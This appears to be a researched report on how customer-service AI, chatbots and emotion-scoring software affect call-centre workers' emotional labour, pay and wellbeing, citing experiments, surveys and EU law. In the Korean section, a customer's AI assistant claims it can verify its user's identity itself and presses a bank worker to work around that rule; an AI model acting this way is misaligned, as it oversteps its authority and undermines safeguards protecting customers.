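Research on working from home gives some idea of what less contact with colleagues can do. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais published an American study of it in *Science* in June 2026. Simon, in *Working from home works against mental health*, reports that they used five national surveys with more than 580,000 respondents. They compared jobs that can be done remotely with jobs that can't, before the pandemic and after its peak, rather than simply comparing people who chose to work at home with people who didn't.

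According to results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is work from home bad for your mental health?* (2026), people in remote-friendly jobs came to spend about one more hour alone per workday than people in other jobs, and their psychological distress rose by 0.1 standard deviations relative to that group. That is a small change for one person and would move someone from the median to about the 54th percentile, but it is an average across a very large group.

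Distress rose about twice as much among people living alone as among those living with family. The chance that someone living alone would spend a whole day without social contact rose by 7 percentage points, or 83%, which implies a rise from about 8% to 15%. The researchers attribute about a third of the general increase in isolation and distress over the period to remote work.

According to Psychiatric News' *As remote work rises mental health declines*, the study couldn't separate fully remote work from hybrid work, and its data end in 2024. British evidence also conflicts with its findings. Cowan and Spearing (2026), in *Loneliness, Mental Health and the Work-From-Home Revolution*, compared people who had been in remote-friendly jobs in 2019 with people who hadn't, and followed them over time. The remote-friendly group was lonelier and had poorer mental health during the pandemic, but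 these differences had disappeared by 2023, even though that group still worked from home more. British workers may have found company elsewhere, or the two countries may differ in other ways.

Neither study is about AI, and workers who use an AI tool in a busy office still have far more human contact than people who work from home. The findings matter most for front-office workers who already work from home, because a quick question to a colleague may be their only friendly conversation of the day. These workers probably have the most to gain from a calming message on the screen and the most to lose if it replaces that conversation.

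For front-office work, the evidence that AI adds support is more direct than the evidence that it displaces colleagues. Workers in the Care-Pilot simulation said that the tool helped at moments when no colleague could. Displacement is inferred from how call-centre workers talk about mistreatment, how the general public chooses between human and AI empathy, and how isolation affects remote workers. A trial that gave the tool to a random half of a team could show whether those workers stopped turning to colleagues. It would miss the effect of shorter breaks or fewer team leaders, because managers usually make those cuts for the whole team.

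## What reaches the worker when a bot speaks to the customer first?

Suppose the airline has a bot answer passengers before its clerks do. The passenger types that her suitcase is missing, and the bot asks for the tag number, opens a claim and tells her she will get a message when the bag turns up. If that satisfies her, no clerk has to read her insults. If it doesn't, she reaches a clerk ten minutes later, after explaining about her insulin three times to a bot that kept sending her a link to the baggage policy.

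The effect on the clerks depends on which customers the bot satisfies and how many clerks the airline keeps. Say 1,000 people contact the airline in a day and 100 of them are hostile. Twenty clerks take 50 contacts each, including 5 hostile ones. The bot then resolves 500 contacts, including only 20 of the hostile ones, because furious people tend to have problems that a bot can't fix. That leaves the clerks with 500 contacts, 80 of them hostile.

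If the airline keeps all 20 clerks, each now takes 4 hostile contacts a day instead of 5. If it keeps only 10, each takes 8. When an employer cuts staff in line with the number of contacts, the hostile contacts per worker change by this factor:

(1 − s) / (1 − r)

The bot resolves a share r of all contacts (0.5) and a share s of hostile contacts (0.2), so the factor is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The load on each remaining worker rises whenever the bot resolves a smaller share of hostile contacts than of all contacts, even though the workforce as a whole faces less abuse. The airline could cut its staff to 16 clerks before any of them had more than 5 hostile contacts a day, but the clerks don't set the staffing level.

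The bot may also make customers hostile. If it wastes so much of their time that 20 of the 420 ordinary customers who still reach a clerk arrive furious, the clerks are back to 100 hostile contacts. Each clerk then handles 5 of these contacts, the same as before the bot, if all 20 clerks stay, and 10 if half of the clerks go.

### An experiment on Taobao

The best evidence on real bots comes from a randomised experiment at Taobao, the Alibaba shopping platform that also tested answer suggestions. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which ran in August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats.

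Alibaba's AI system was "agentic", meaning it served customers itself instead of advising a worker. It used the customer's orders and earlier chats to work out the problem, asked follow-up questions and applied the company's standard procedures. Alibaba let it handle only routine problems, which were often about payments and made up 5.8% of the chats in the study.

A human supervised each of these chats while serving other customers. One monitoring program checked for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubted the service, and another checked for requests the AI couldn't handle. Either program could transfer the chat to the supervisor, who could also step in unprompted.

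The company gave the system to 302 workers, chosen at random by employee number, while 345 worked without it. Nobody had it in the first half of August, so Wang and colleagues could compare how each group's results changed after the 15th.

With the AI system, routine chats became about 15% shorter, but customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days didn't change significantly, although an analysis of hourly instead of daily data showed a rise of 2.5 percentage points.

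In chats where the AI took no part, ratings rose by 0.091 points. Workers with access to the AI switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI freed some of their attention for customers who needed a person. The gain is small, but it suggests some relief, since better-served customers probably give workers less trouble.

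Alibaba didn't use the time saved to give workers more customers at once. Workers with the AI system had as many chats open at the same time as workers without it, counting those they only supervised. Their situation was therefore closer to the case where all 20 clerks keep their jobs than to the case where 10 remain after a cut.

### Taking over from the AI

The effect on routine chats is an average across handovers that differed widely. Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 AI-started chats with similar chats that a worker without the system handled from start to finish. The table shows how the AI-started chats differed from their pairs.

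| What happened | Chats | Length | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI handed over for a technical reason | 4,879 | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
| AI handed over because of the customer's emotions | 954 | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 1,362 | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

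Wang and colleagues report the increase in length after emotional handovers as 40.8%. That figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to an increase of about 50% (e^0.408 ≈ 1.50). The table converts the other lengths in the same way.

When a worker took over because the AI had reached the limits of its abilities, the chat took longer, but customers ended up as satisfied as if they had dealt with a person throughout. When customers were already upset, chats took 50% longer, ratings were 0.928 points lower, and customers were more likely to come back.

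Workers also put less effort into these chats, sending an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional handover compared with 10.0 after a technical one. According to a language model's scores of the transcripts, they asked fewer useful questions, offered vaguer solutions and took the initiative in 44% of chats instead of 58%. Their empathy scores barely differed, at about 1.7 on a three-point scale where 2 means general or stock sympathy. Showing similar empathy while doing less about the problem resembles surface acting, though transcripts can't show what the workers felt.

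Wang and colleagues call the drop in effort large, but a difference of one message in ten is modest. Workers also contributed a much smaller share of the whole conversation after emotional handovers (43% against 65%), but this is partly because the AI had talked for longer before them.

They attribute this to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying once they learn from experience that effort makes no difference. Pay may also have played a part. Taobao's workers are freelancers who earn a fixed amount per chat. Alibaba multiplied this by a quality bonus for chats that only people could handle, but seems to have paid for routine ones by volume alone. Workers therefore had little financial reason to spend a long time soothing a customer the AI had annoyed.

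Some workers may not want to fix the problems a bot leaves them. Tian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI service failure on human employee behavior*, surveyed 284 pairs of employees and supervisors in 15 hotels in Guangzhou, China. When AI failed, employees who felt like outsiders in the company tended to take pleasure in the failure and then to procrastinate. Freelancers who answer Taobao's customers from home could easily feel like outsiders too.

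### How much of this did the AI cause?

The comparison probably exaggerates the damage in emotional handovers. Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, the type of problem and the worker's record. But the customers in the emotional group became upset later, and many in the matched chats presumably never did.

Two customers might both open with "Hello, where is my refund?" One learns that she isn't entitled to a refund and loses her temper, and the other gets her money. If the AI dealt with the first and a person with the second, their opening messages would match, but the gap in their ratings would have little to do with who answered. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by also running the frustration-detection program on the control workers' chats and comparing only the customers it flagged.

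In the chats that the AI finished alone, this bias should work the other way, because neither monitoring program had flagged those customers and no supervisor had seen a reason to step in. Their ratings still fell by 0.86 points, although they came back no more often than the customers of human workers. Wang and colleagues suspect that these customers disliked how the AI communicated. A dissatisfied customer who leaves quietly does no harm to a worker that day, but she may begin her next chat in a worse mood.

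Timing probably matters too. Emotional handovers tended to come late in a chat, when frustration had built up, whereas technical handovers and the workers' own interventions came earlier. Wang and colleagues therefore sensibly recommend stepping in early, but nobody randomised the timing, and workers may have chosen to step into the chats that looked easiest to save.

Emotional handovers were also rare. Before matching, there were 972 among 302 workers in 17 days, or about one per worker every five days. If an employer gave the AI half of a worker's 50 daily chats and the same 8% led to emotional handovers, the worker would take over about two exasperated customers every day. AI models have become much better since August 2024, which should lower the rate, but employers may also give better models harder chats.

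The experiment did not measure exhaustion, depersonalisation or resignations, though Wang and colleagues warn that making some workers full-time supervisors of the AI could exhaust them. These specialists might spot trouble sooner, but they would spend their days with customers the AI had failed and might gradually forget how to do the ordinary work. About 13% of handovers were emotional, so a specialist who took 50 a day would deal with six or seven frustrated customers. Sharing the supervision among all workers avoids that concentration, but a worker busy with other customers may notice too late that one of the AI's chats is going wrong.

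### Patchwork labour in South Korea

Accounts from South Korea are bleaker. The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026) describes the experience of a bank customer service worker, given the pseudonym Kim Ji-hyun. Korean call centres began using chatbots and voice recognition for routine enquiries about three years ago. Some customers now spend a long time on automated menus without getting help, and are already shouting or swearing when they reach a person. They are also reluctant to hang up because they fear they won't reach anyone again.

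Kim estimates that customers express irritation about three times as often as they did before. This is one worker's impression after eight years in the job, and she may remember the angry calls best. Her estimate also doesn't show whether there are more angry customers or fewer calm ones. In the airline example, the hostile share of the clerks' contacts rises from 10% to 16% even if the bot doesn't annoy anyone.

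According to The Korea Times, 60.8% of the call-centre workers whom a Korean trade union federation's researchers surveyed said their working conditions had got worse since digital technologies, including AI, arrived. The figure covers much more than service bots, and "working conditions" can mean anything from pay to toilet breaks, so it is weak evidence about emotional exhaustion.

Kim Ae-ra, a researcher at the Korean Women's Development Institute, calls the work left for people "patchwork labour". AI splits a job into small tasks and completes the ones it can, and workers have to stitch the rest together. She argues that emotional work is more concentrated in these remaining tasks.

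Her idea includes problems that a count of hostile contacts leaves out. A clerk who takes over from a bot receives a furious passenger, a half-finished claim with the wrong tag number and perhaps a promise that the airline can't keep. Unlike a clerk who handles the complaint from the start, he has to find out what the bot told the passenger before he can look for the suitcase, and asking her to repeat herself may make her angrier.

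In Korea this work falls largely on women, who have traditionally done most customer service and care work. The Korea Times cites International Labour Organization research that puts exposure to AI at 29% in female-dominated occupations and 16% in male-dominated ones. Exposure means only that AI could affect a job's tasks, and it may bring relief as well as extra work.

### When the customer sends an AI too

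In November 2026, Kim Ji-hyun began getting calls from customers' own AI assistants. She estimated that the calls rose from about one a week to two or three a day within a fortnight.

These callers are hard to get off the phone, though they aren't rude. For some transactions, such as reopening a housing savings account, the bank must confirm that it is speaking to the customer. An assistant told Kim that it could verify the customer's identity itself. After she explained at length why it couldn't, it said that its user was too busy to talk and asked the call centre to ring the user directly. Kim eventually rang the user while her other calls piled up.

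On one of these calls she hesitated over her usual "Have a nice day", unsure whom she was saying it to. Emotional labour usually aims to produce a feeling in somebody else, but here there was nobody to feel anything. A worker whose employer requires the same warmth on every call must still perform it, though presumably with less at stake than when a person is shouting.

AI callers could protect workers. If a passenger sends an AI assistant to argue about her suitcase, the airline clerk doesn't hear her scream or read that he is stupid. The drawback is that persisting takes the customer no effort. A person who demands that the airline replace her whole wardrobe gets tired after half an hour on the phone, but her assistant can call every hour and politely repeat the demand. The clerk would face less abuse but more entitlement. So far, the only evidence is one bank worker's experience over a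 few weeks.

### Do customers take a bot's failure out on people?

The Korean accounts imply that bots make customers angrier, as well as leaving the angry ones for workers to deal with. Experiments support parts of this claim.

Huang and Dootson (2022), in *Chatbots and service failure*, used data from 145 participants to study when a chatbot's failure leads to aggression, according to AdNews' *A way to prevent anger with chatbot failures*. Customers were more likely to become aggressive if they learned only after the bot had failed that they could talk to a person. The researchers found that this late disclosure encouraged emotion-focused coping, in which people deal with their feelings about a problem instead of the problem itself.

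As a remedy, the researchers recommend mentioning the human option at the start. But *Chatbots cost-effective but can create customer fury*, from Dootson's university in Australia, QUT, reports that the effect reversed among customers who saw themselves as taking a very active part in the service. They reacted more aggressively when they heard about the human option early. Dootson suggests that such customers may conclude that the company has staff available but doesn't think them worth a person's time. The passenger with the insulin might well react this way.

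The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) describes an analysis of nearly 35,000 chats between a mobile phone company's customers and its bot. When customers were angry, a humanlike appearance reduced their satisfaction. The researchers attribute this to a human-looking bot raising expectations of help that it can't meet.

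*Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures* found that, in simulated service failures, a human agent softened participants' negative judgements, while a chatbot made them worse. *When Chatbots Cause Trouble* examined whether customers avoid a brand after its bot fails, which would be bad for the company but would spare its workers.

None of these experiments followed customers from a failed bot to a person and measured how they treated that person. Researchers could come close to measuring this with Alibaba's data. The company randomly chose whose routine chats would start with the AI, so researchers could skip matching and count the insults that workers in each group received in those chats. The count would show whether starting with the bot reduced or increased the abuse that reached workers.

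### Why a friendly bot might also be a problem

A bot might harm workers even when it works properly. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, argue that when a machine seems to have feelings, people put it in the same mental category as humans. People still think it has less of a mind than a human, so including it lowers their view of humans in general.

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of a humanoid robot dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance were more inclined to see it as having a mind. They were also more willing to support harsh policies towards employees, such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms and tracking warehouse staff with wristbands. Their average support was 3.04 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.64 among those who saw the parkour (d = 0.38).

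A second experiment, with 451 people, supports the explanation. When participants read that the robot also had X-ray and thermal vision, the effect reversed, and those who had seen it dance rated other people as more human than did those who had seen it do parkour. The robot apparently seemed so unlike people that they looked more human by contrast.

The participants judged company policies in a survey and had not just been arguing with a bot. Supporting capsule rooms is also quite different from insulting a clerk. But if the effect carries over to customer service, employers could face an awkward choice, because a warm, sympathetic bot that keeps a customer calm might also lead her to treat the next worker more like a machine.

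LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* suggests that companies emphasise how AI differs from humans and remind customers when they are talking to a real person. A handover message such as "You are now talking to Daniel at the baggage desk" would cost nothing and might save Daniel some of the effort of proving that he isn't a bot, as workers in text-based service already have to do.

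### Letting the bot take the abuse

The case for bots is strongest where the job consists mostly of unpleasant conversations. Fang and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments with a firm that collects overdue loans. Debt collectors have to be friendly to some borrowers and stern with others, whatever mood they are in, and borrowers have reason to be hostile.

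The AI displayed the required emotion more accurately than the human collectors did. It also collected 49% to 94% more money, provided the firm had told it to show the right emotion. The right emotion was positive for borrowers who were slightly late and negative for those who repeatedly paid late. The AI's advantage was larger when the right emotion was negative.

When the instructions were wrong, the AI did worse than people because it followed them anyway. A human collector told to be stern with a debtor who is only slightly late can hear that sternness isn't working and soften his tone. That kind of judgement is part of what makes emotional labour tiring, and these results suggest it is also useful to the employer.

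Fang and colleagues recommend using AI to reduce burnout among front-line employees. Their main results are financial, but the reasoning is straightforward, since a worker can't be worn down by a call he never takes. No colleague has to take it instead, so the AI relieves the burden rather than shifting it to another worker, at least for those who still have a job. However, a machine that can sound displeased all day without tiring may add to the distress of borrowers who are already short of money.

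The firm also hid from borrowers that the caller was AI. If they had known, they might have taken its expressions of displeasure less seriously, in which case an employer would have to give up some of the benefit to be honest.

For ordinary complaints, Texas McCombs' *How Can (A)I Help You?* describes a compromise in which AI that detects emotions responds to irate customers first, and workers step in when a case needs more nuance or the customer demands more. This would spare workers the customers who only want to vent or who accept the first offer. The Taobao results point to a danger in this handoff, because the customers who reach workers are the ones the bot has failed to calm.

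### Anger as a way to get a better offer

A bot that responds to anger also gives customers a reason to display it. Suppose the airline's bot scores the anger in each complaint from 0 to 10 and offers £10 in compensation per point. A passenger whose honest message scores 4 would get £40. If she adds capitals, insults and a threat to sue, her message scores 7 and she gets £70. She will do so if the extra £30 is worth the effort and embarrassment to her.

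Yu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users*, analyse this situation with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. An earlier version in Yu (2023), in *Algorithms and User Behaviors*, sets out the model. Each customer has a natural level of anger, η, and an ability to exaggerate, γ. She chooses how much anger to express, x, and the AI detects it with some error, e:

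x̂ = x + e

The company then offers compensation y based on x̂. It wants y to match the customer's natural anger η, and its loss is (y − η)². Paying too much wastes money, and paying too little may lose the customer.

In most cases the company does best by making its offers less sensitive to anger than the AI's score would suggest. The airline could offer a flat £20 plus £5 per point. The honest passenger would still get £40, but exaggerating by three points would now earn her only £15 more. But if naturally calm customers are also the best at exaggerating, the company may do better by reacting more strongly to anger, which creates what Yu calls a "rat race", in which everybody escalates.

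Under these policies, customers who are both naturally expressive and good at exaggerating gain, while others lose. Customers are worse off on average, even though the company profits. The model also implies, oddly, that a less accurate AI can be better for society, because the company gives an unreliable score less weight and customers then have less reason to exaggerate.

The model doesn't show how often people do this. Exaggerated anger is older than AI. ScienceBlog's *Consumer anger pays off* describes experiments from 2009 on customers who exaggerate their anger to get a better deal from another person, which can work but can also backfire.

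*Chatbots in Disguise* offers more direct evidence from two laboratory experiments on complaints to a food delivery platform. The researchers told participants that the agent was a chatbot, ChatGPT or a human, or did not disclose its identity. Only the undisclosed group showed significant strategic behaviour. They reported feeling less negative than the others but wrote more negatively, and they were the least satisfied. Knowing that they were talking to a bot did not by itself make people exaggerate, which is a good argument for telling them. The result might differ if customers also knew that the bot gave more compensation for angrier complaints.

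Workers may end up receiving anger that customers have exaggerated to get past the bot. On Taobao, signs of frustration were one trigger for a handover to a worker. If customers discover that swearing is the quickest way to reach a person, even calm ones will swear. The clerk can't tell whether a passenger typing in capital letters is frightened about her insulin or has read online that capitals get you a human, and he has to stay pleasant in either case. If he begins to suspect that most of the anger is an act, he may stop believing the customers who mean it, which is close to depersonalisation.

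An employer could prevent much of this by letting customers reach a person when they ask politely. Workers would handle more contacts, and customers who resent having to talk to a bot at all would still be unhappy, but the bot would no longer reward the behaviour that wears workers out.

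## Does software that scores emotion add to the work it measures?

When a passenger phones instead of typing, the airline can use software to score the conversation. The clerk may see the score as a live prompt, his manager may see it as a monthly average, and the airline may use it to set the clerk's bonus. The clerk then has to calm the passenger in a way that also scores well.

The software usually turns the recording into text and labels who said what. It can then rate the words, counting "thank you" as positive and "useless" as negative. It can also rate how the voice sounds, including its pitch, loudness and speed.

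Budapest Bank in Hungary used software to detect keywords and emotions in recorded calls. Each night the software analysed the new recordings and estimated how customers had felt, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to ring back. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* reports that the bank also used the results to rate its call handlers' work.

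Using an emotion score to decide whether to ring back an angry customer is very different from using it to rate a worker. An estimate of the customer's anger can warn a worker or prompt an apology. Employers can also use an estimate of the worker's emotion to check whether he is performing the emotional labour they expect. An employer who judges a worker by the customer's anger may penalise him for a mood he didn't cause.

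### One angry call, three possible scores

Suppose the passenger without her insulin rings the baggage desk. The software rates every sentence from −1 to 1. Her sentences average −0.8 in the first half of the call, when she is shouting, and −0.2 in the second half, once the clerk has arranged a courier. The clerk's sentences average 0.4 throughout. His next caller only wants to know when the desk opens. Her sentences average 0.2 throughout, and his average 0.4 again.

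If both people speak equally often, the clerk's score depends on what the airline has told the software to count:

| What the software scores | Insulin call | Opening-hours call |
|---|---|---|
| Everything both people say | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Only the clerk's words | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The change in the caller's mood | +0.60 | 0 |

The clerk's insulin call scores worse than his other call on the first measure but better on the third. Even a score for his words alone could mislead, because a simple program might count "sorry" and "frightening" as negative in "I'm sorry, it must be frightening to run out of insulin."

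The first measure can also penalise clerks when an employer introduces a service bot. Suppose the airline pays a bonus to clerks who average at least 0.25. A clerk with 5 calls like the insulin one and 45 like the other averages 0.265 and gets the bonus. If the airline introduces a bot and cuts half its clerks, as in the earlier example, 8 of his 50 calls are hostile. His average falls to 0.244 and he loses the bonus, although he handles every call as well as before.

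### Pay and appeals in British call centres

The best recent evidence on how employers use these scores comes from Britain. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of the workers surveyed were under constant voice recording. This typically but not always includes sentiment analysis, so the share whose calls software scores is probably somewhat lower.

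According to the representatives, scores related to sentiment can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. If bonuses made up 30% of someone's pay, the scores could change their total pay by up to 12%. The 40% figure is a maximum reported by people whose job is to take up workers' complaints, so it doesn't show what a typical worker loses.

Some workers reported that their performance scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and the software's developers usually told them that it analysed only the technical content of calls. Many workers suspected it also judged tone, which could penalise those who had certain accents or were neurodiverse. A worker who doesn't know what lowered their score can't fix the problem, and may try to sound cheerful all the time just in case.

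Employers have a good argument for scoring every call. Supervisors used to judge workers on a small sample, which could include an unusual number of hostile calls by chance. If 10% of all calls are hostile and a supervisor listens to five of each clerk's calls, about 8% of clerks will have at least two hostile calls in their sample and might look much worse than their colleagues. Software can apply the same standard to every call, and the larger record makes it easier to find recurring problems and see what training each clerk needs. If half the clerks score badly on calls about lost medicine, the airline can teach them about the courier.

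Scoring every call removes sampling error, but it doesn't correct a consistent error in the scoring. If the software classifies a clerk's accent as irritation, it will do so a thousand times a month, and his average will look reliable even though it is wrong.

A manager who can listen to the call and correct the score gives workers some protection. Pannini and Benassi found that workers seemed less negative about sentiment analysis where they could easily challenge a score. In other call centres, reviews were hard to get, and many managers had little idea how the software reached its results. Employers who allow appeals may also treat their staff better in other ways, so appeals may not explain the whole difference in attitudes.

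Appeals also take work. If the ten clerks left at the airline each challenged the scores of their eight hostile calls every day, a manager would have to listen to 80 recordings a day, most of them full of shouting. The clerks would have to go back over calls they would rather forget. Automatically excluding calls with abusive customers from the score would spare the manager and the clerks this work, provided the software could recognise abuse.

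### Performing for the software

Workers normally direct emotional labour at customers. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) describe in *Emotion AI at Work* how workers can also direct it at software. In 2021 the researchers interviewed 15 American workers, six of whom knew that their employer used AI to infer their emotions. Three of the six were customer service representatives.

When the software rated one representative as not perky enough during calls, she received the message "Hey, we need you to smile more, you got this!" She found working under it draining. The prompt calls only for surface acting, and it may also be bad advice. A passenger who is afraid of running out of insulin probably wants a serious voice, and a clerk who brightens up in response to the prompt could make her angrier.

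Live prompts may also come too late, because the clerk has usually noticed a customer's anger by the time software detects it. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) argues that detecting emotion a customer has already expressed in text does little to prevent escalation, and that developers should try to predict emotion instead.

Another representative's call centre analysed his face through a webcam. He said employees had to sign a consent form to keep their jobs. When managers saw signs of dissatisfaction in a colleague's emotion data and other records, they began to doubt whether that person was up to the role. Under such a system, a worker has to look content with the job as well as pleasant to customers. Workers complained about the system only face to face, so that no software would record them. This makes it harder for colleagues to support one another, especially when they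 work from home and have no private place to talk.

Several workers used emotional labour to protect their privacy. One teacher, whose employer analysed her online lessons, controlled her face and voice so the software wouldn't reveal that she disagreed with a lesson plan. A healthcare aide described a pregnant colleague who felt forced to disclose her pregnancy to explain the negative emotions the software had detected. The colleague's employer told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

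These are serious harms, but the study can't show how common they are. Nine of the 15 workers did not know of any such software at their workplace and had to imagine it, and the researchers did not measure burnout. The accounts from people who had worked under it are still good evidence that the extra labour exists. A related study, *Data subjects' perspectives on emotion artificial intelligence use in the workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023), found that people expected either to conform, partly through emotional labour, or to refuse, for example by quitting. The researchers argue that some of the harm would remain even if the software were accurate and unbiased. Accurate software would still detect anger that a clerk was trying to hide.

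How much of this the software causes is less clear. *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026) draws on interviews with 34 call-centre workers in Britain and Greece in 2022 and early 2023. The workers described monitoring of everything from toilet breaks to tone of voice. One in Greece said, "you are meant to please the system" rather than help the caller. Another recalled being told in feedback to show more empathy, lower her voice and speak faster, which is hard to do while a caller is shouting. Bonuses depended on both statistics and two evaluations a week.

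Yet many of these workers blamed managers more than technology. They said lenient supervisors overlooked small lapses, while micromanagers used the same statistics to push people out. At BT, the British telecoms company, one worker said a bored manager might pick a new figure to monitor. Dencik and colleagues found many of the BT interviewees through a trade union, which may have made criticism of management more common. Still, the pattern fits the British finding on appeals.

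Supervisors listened to calls and criticised workers' tone long before AI, so workers already had to perform for an evaluator. But when a supervisor checked only a few calls, a worker could get away with a flat "goodbye" on most of the others. If software scores every call, workers can't safely relax on any of them. Nobody has yet run an experiment, such as switching off the scores for a random half of a call centre's workers, to test whether this raises exhaustion.

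### Whose emotions the software misreads

Software that infers emotion from speech still makes many mistakes. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared seven models with expert listeners. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with the experts' ratings, which means they shared only about 18% of their variation. The researchers consider this reasonable agreement, and it may be good enough to spot a trend across a whole call centre, but it is a poor basis for deciding one worker's bonus.

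Results also get worse outside the laboratory. *EmoS* (2026) describes a model that scored 83.8% on the paper's own test of emotional understanding, which used synthesised speech. On real speech from YouTube, with its background noise and hesitations, the model scored 62.9%, while two older general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio, scored 43.3% and 36.0%. Newer models may do better, but employers often keep call-centre software for years.

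When emotion scores affect pay, the most important question is whether the errors fall evenly across workers. Random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of calls, but errors tied to a person's voice don't.

Accents can cause errors at the first step, when the software transcribes speech. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites Koenecke and colleagues' tests of five commercial systems, which averaged 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. These tests are several years old, and speech recognition has improved since. But a system that regularly mistakes "bag" for "bad" would lower a baggage clerk's score many times a day. *CO-VADA* (2025) lists earlier findings of poorer recognition for Scottish, non-American and non-native accents, and for elderly speakers.

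An emotion score can be unfair even when the transcript is correct. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined how emotion-recognition models interpret tweets in African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary. As the title suggests, the concern is that the models reproduce a stereotype of Black people as angry. Workers usually speak more formally on customer service calls than people write in tweets, so the problem may be smaller at work.

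Volume is also an unreliable sign of emotion, since a worker might speak loudly because the passenger is hard of hearing or the office is noisy. Qin and colleagues found that most workers at the Chinese power company ignored the assistant's volume-based labels, but a worker can't ignore a score that affects his pay.

Some disabilities change the voice. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database*, recorded 39 people with dysarthria, a condition in which poor muscle control makes speech unclear, and 29 people without it. Software identified the emotion correctly 60% of the time for speakers with dysarthria and 78% for the others. *How neurotypical listeners recognize emotions expressed through vocal cues* describes earlier research in which autistic males spoke more slowly and more loudly than other speakers.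 That work concerned human listeners, but software that treats loudness as anger could easily penalise a calm autistic clerk.

Some studies find a bias, but *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) found no significant differences by age or language when 12 teenagers and 12 adults over 55 acted out emotions in Danish and English. With so few people, the study was likely to detect only a large difference. The software had some difficulty with high-energy emotions, which include anger.

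### What EU law bans

The European Union's AI Act bans some of this software. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble cites the unequal power of employers and workers, as well as doubts about the science.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They aren't binding, but they discuss call centres directly:

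- A call centre may not use webcams or voice recognition to track its workers' emotions, such as anger.
- It may track customers' emotions, for example to help workers cope with angry callers.
- It may use emotion recognition for a worker's own training if the personnel department doesn't see the results and they can't affect the worker's assessment or promotion.

The webcam system in the American call centre would therefore be illegal in the EU. A prompt to smile might be allowed as training if only the worker saw it. Employers can't avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Under the guidelines, the medical and safety exceptions are narrow and don't cover software that monitors workers' voices for signs of burnout, even though such monitoring could benefit workers.

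The largest gap in the ban is written text. The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as the face, voice or typing rhythm, so sentiment analysis of text falls outside it. An employer who scores how a clerk sounds breaks the law, but might not if they transcribe the call and score only the words. This is unclear because the guidelines don't discuss transcripts of speech, and their example is software that judges the tone of an article.

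Calls also contain two voices. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that a system aimed at customers may also read employees' emotions, and that the guidelines deal with this only superficially. Recording each speaker separately would help, but it wouldn't protect the clerk on the insulin call, because an employer could lawfully measure the passenger's anger and then hold it against the clerk. The ban may not apply to this practice because it infers nothing about the clerk's own emotions, even though it is arguably the least fair way to score him.

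National authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Supervision is fragmented and decentralised, according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum series, so enforcement may differ between countries.

In 2022, before the ban applied, the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (about €675,000) for its nightly analysis of calls, which it had not disclosed to customers. The authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that employees need separate consideration because they are in a subordinate position. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank Stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) adds that the bank had to use only the employee data it needed and inform employees properly.

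Systems not covered by the ban may still count as high-risk under the AI Act. This category includes emotion recognition aimed at customers and AI that employers use to evaluate workers' performance, so it should cover many scores based only on text. Developers must manage risks, test accuracy and keep records. Employers must tell workers about the system before using it and put a competent person in charge of oversight. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027.

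The oversight duty will help a clerk with an unfair score most if the person in charge has time to listen to the call and authority to change the result. The British workers Pannini and Benassi surveyed won't benefit from it directly, because the United Kingdom has no law specifically on AI and leaves the matter to existing regulators.

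## Has AI been shown to lower burnout in service jobs?

Nobody has yet shown that AI lowers burnout in front-office jobs. That would take a randomised trial that measured burnout in these jobs, and nobody appears to have published one.

The broadest search for such evidence is Fang, Han and Ma's *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* (2026). They searched four research databases and Google Scholar for studies of AI and burnout in any occupation, up to 31 March 2026. They screened 936 records and kept 43 studies, 20 of which measured burnout or one of its parts. Only three of the 43 were randomised trials, all in healthcare. Only one of the 20 came from the hotel trade, and it was a one-off survey.

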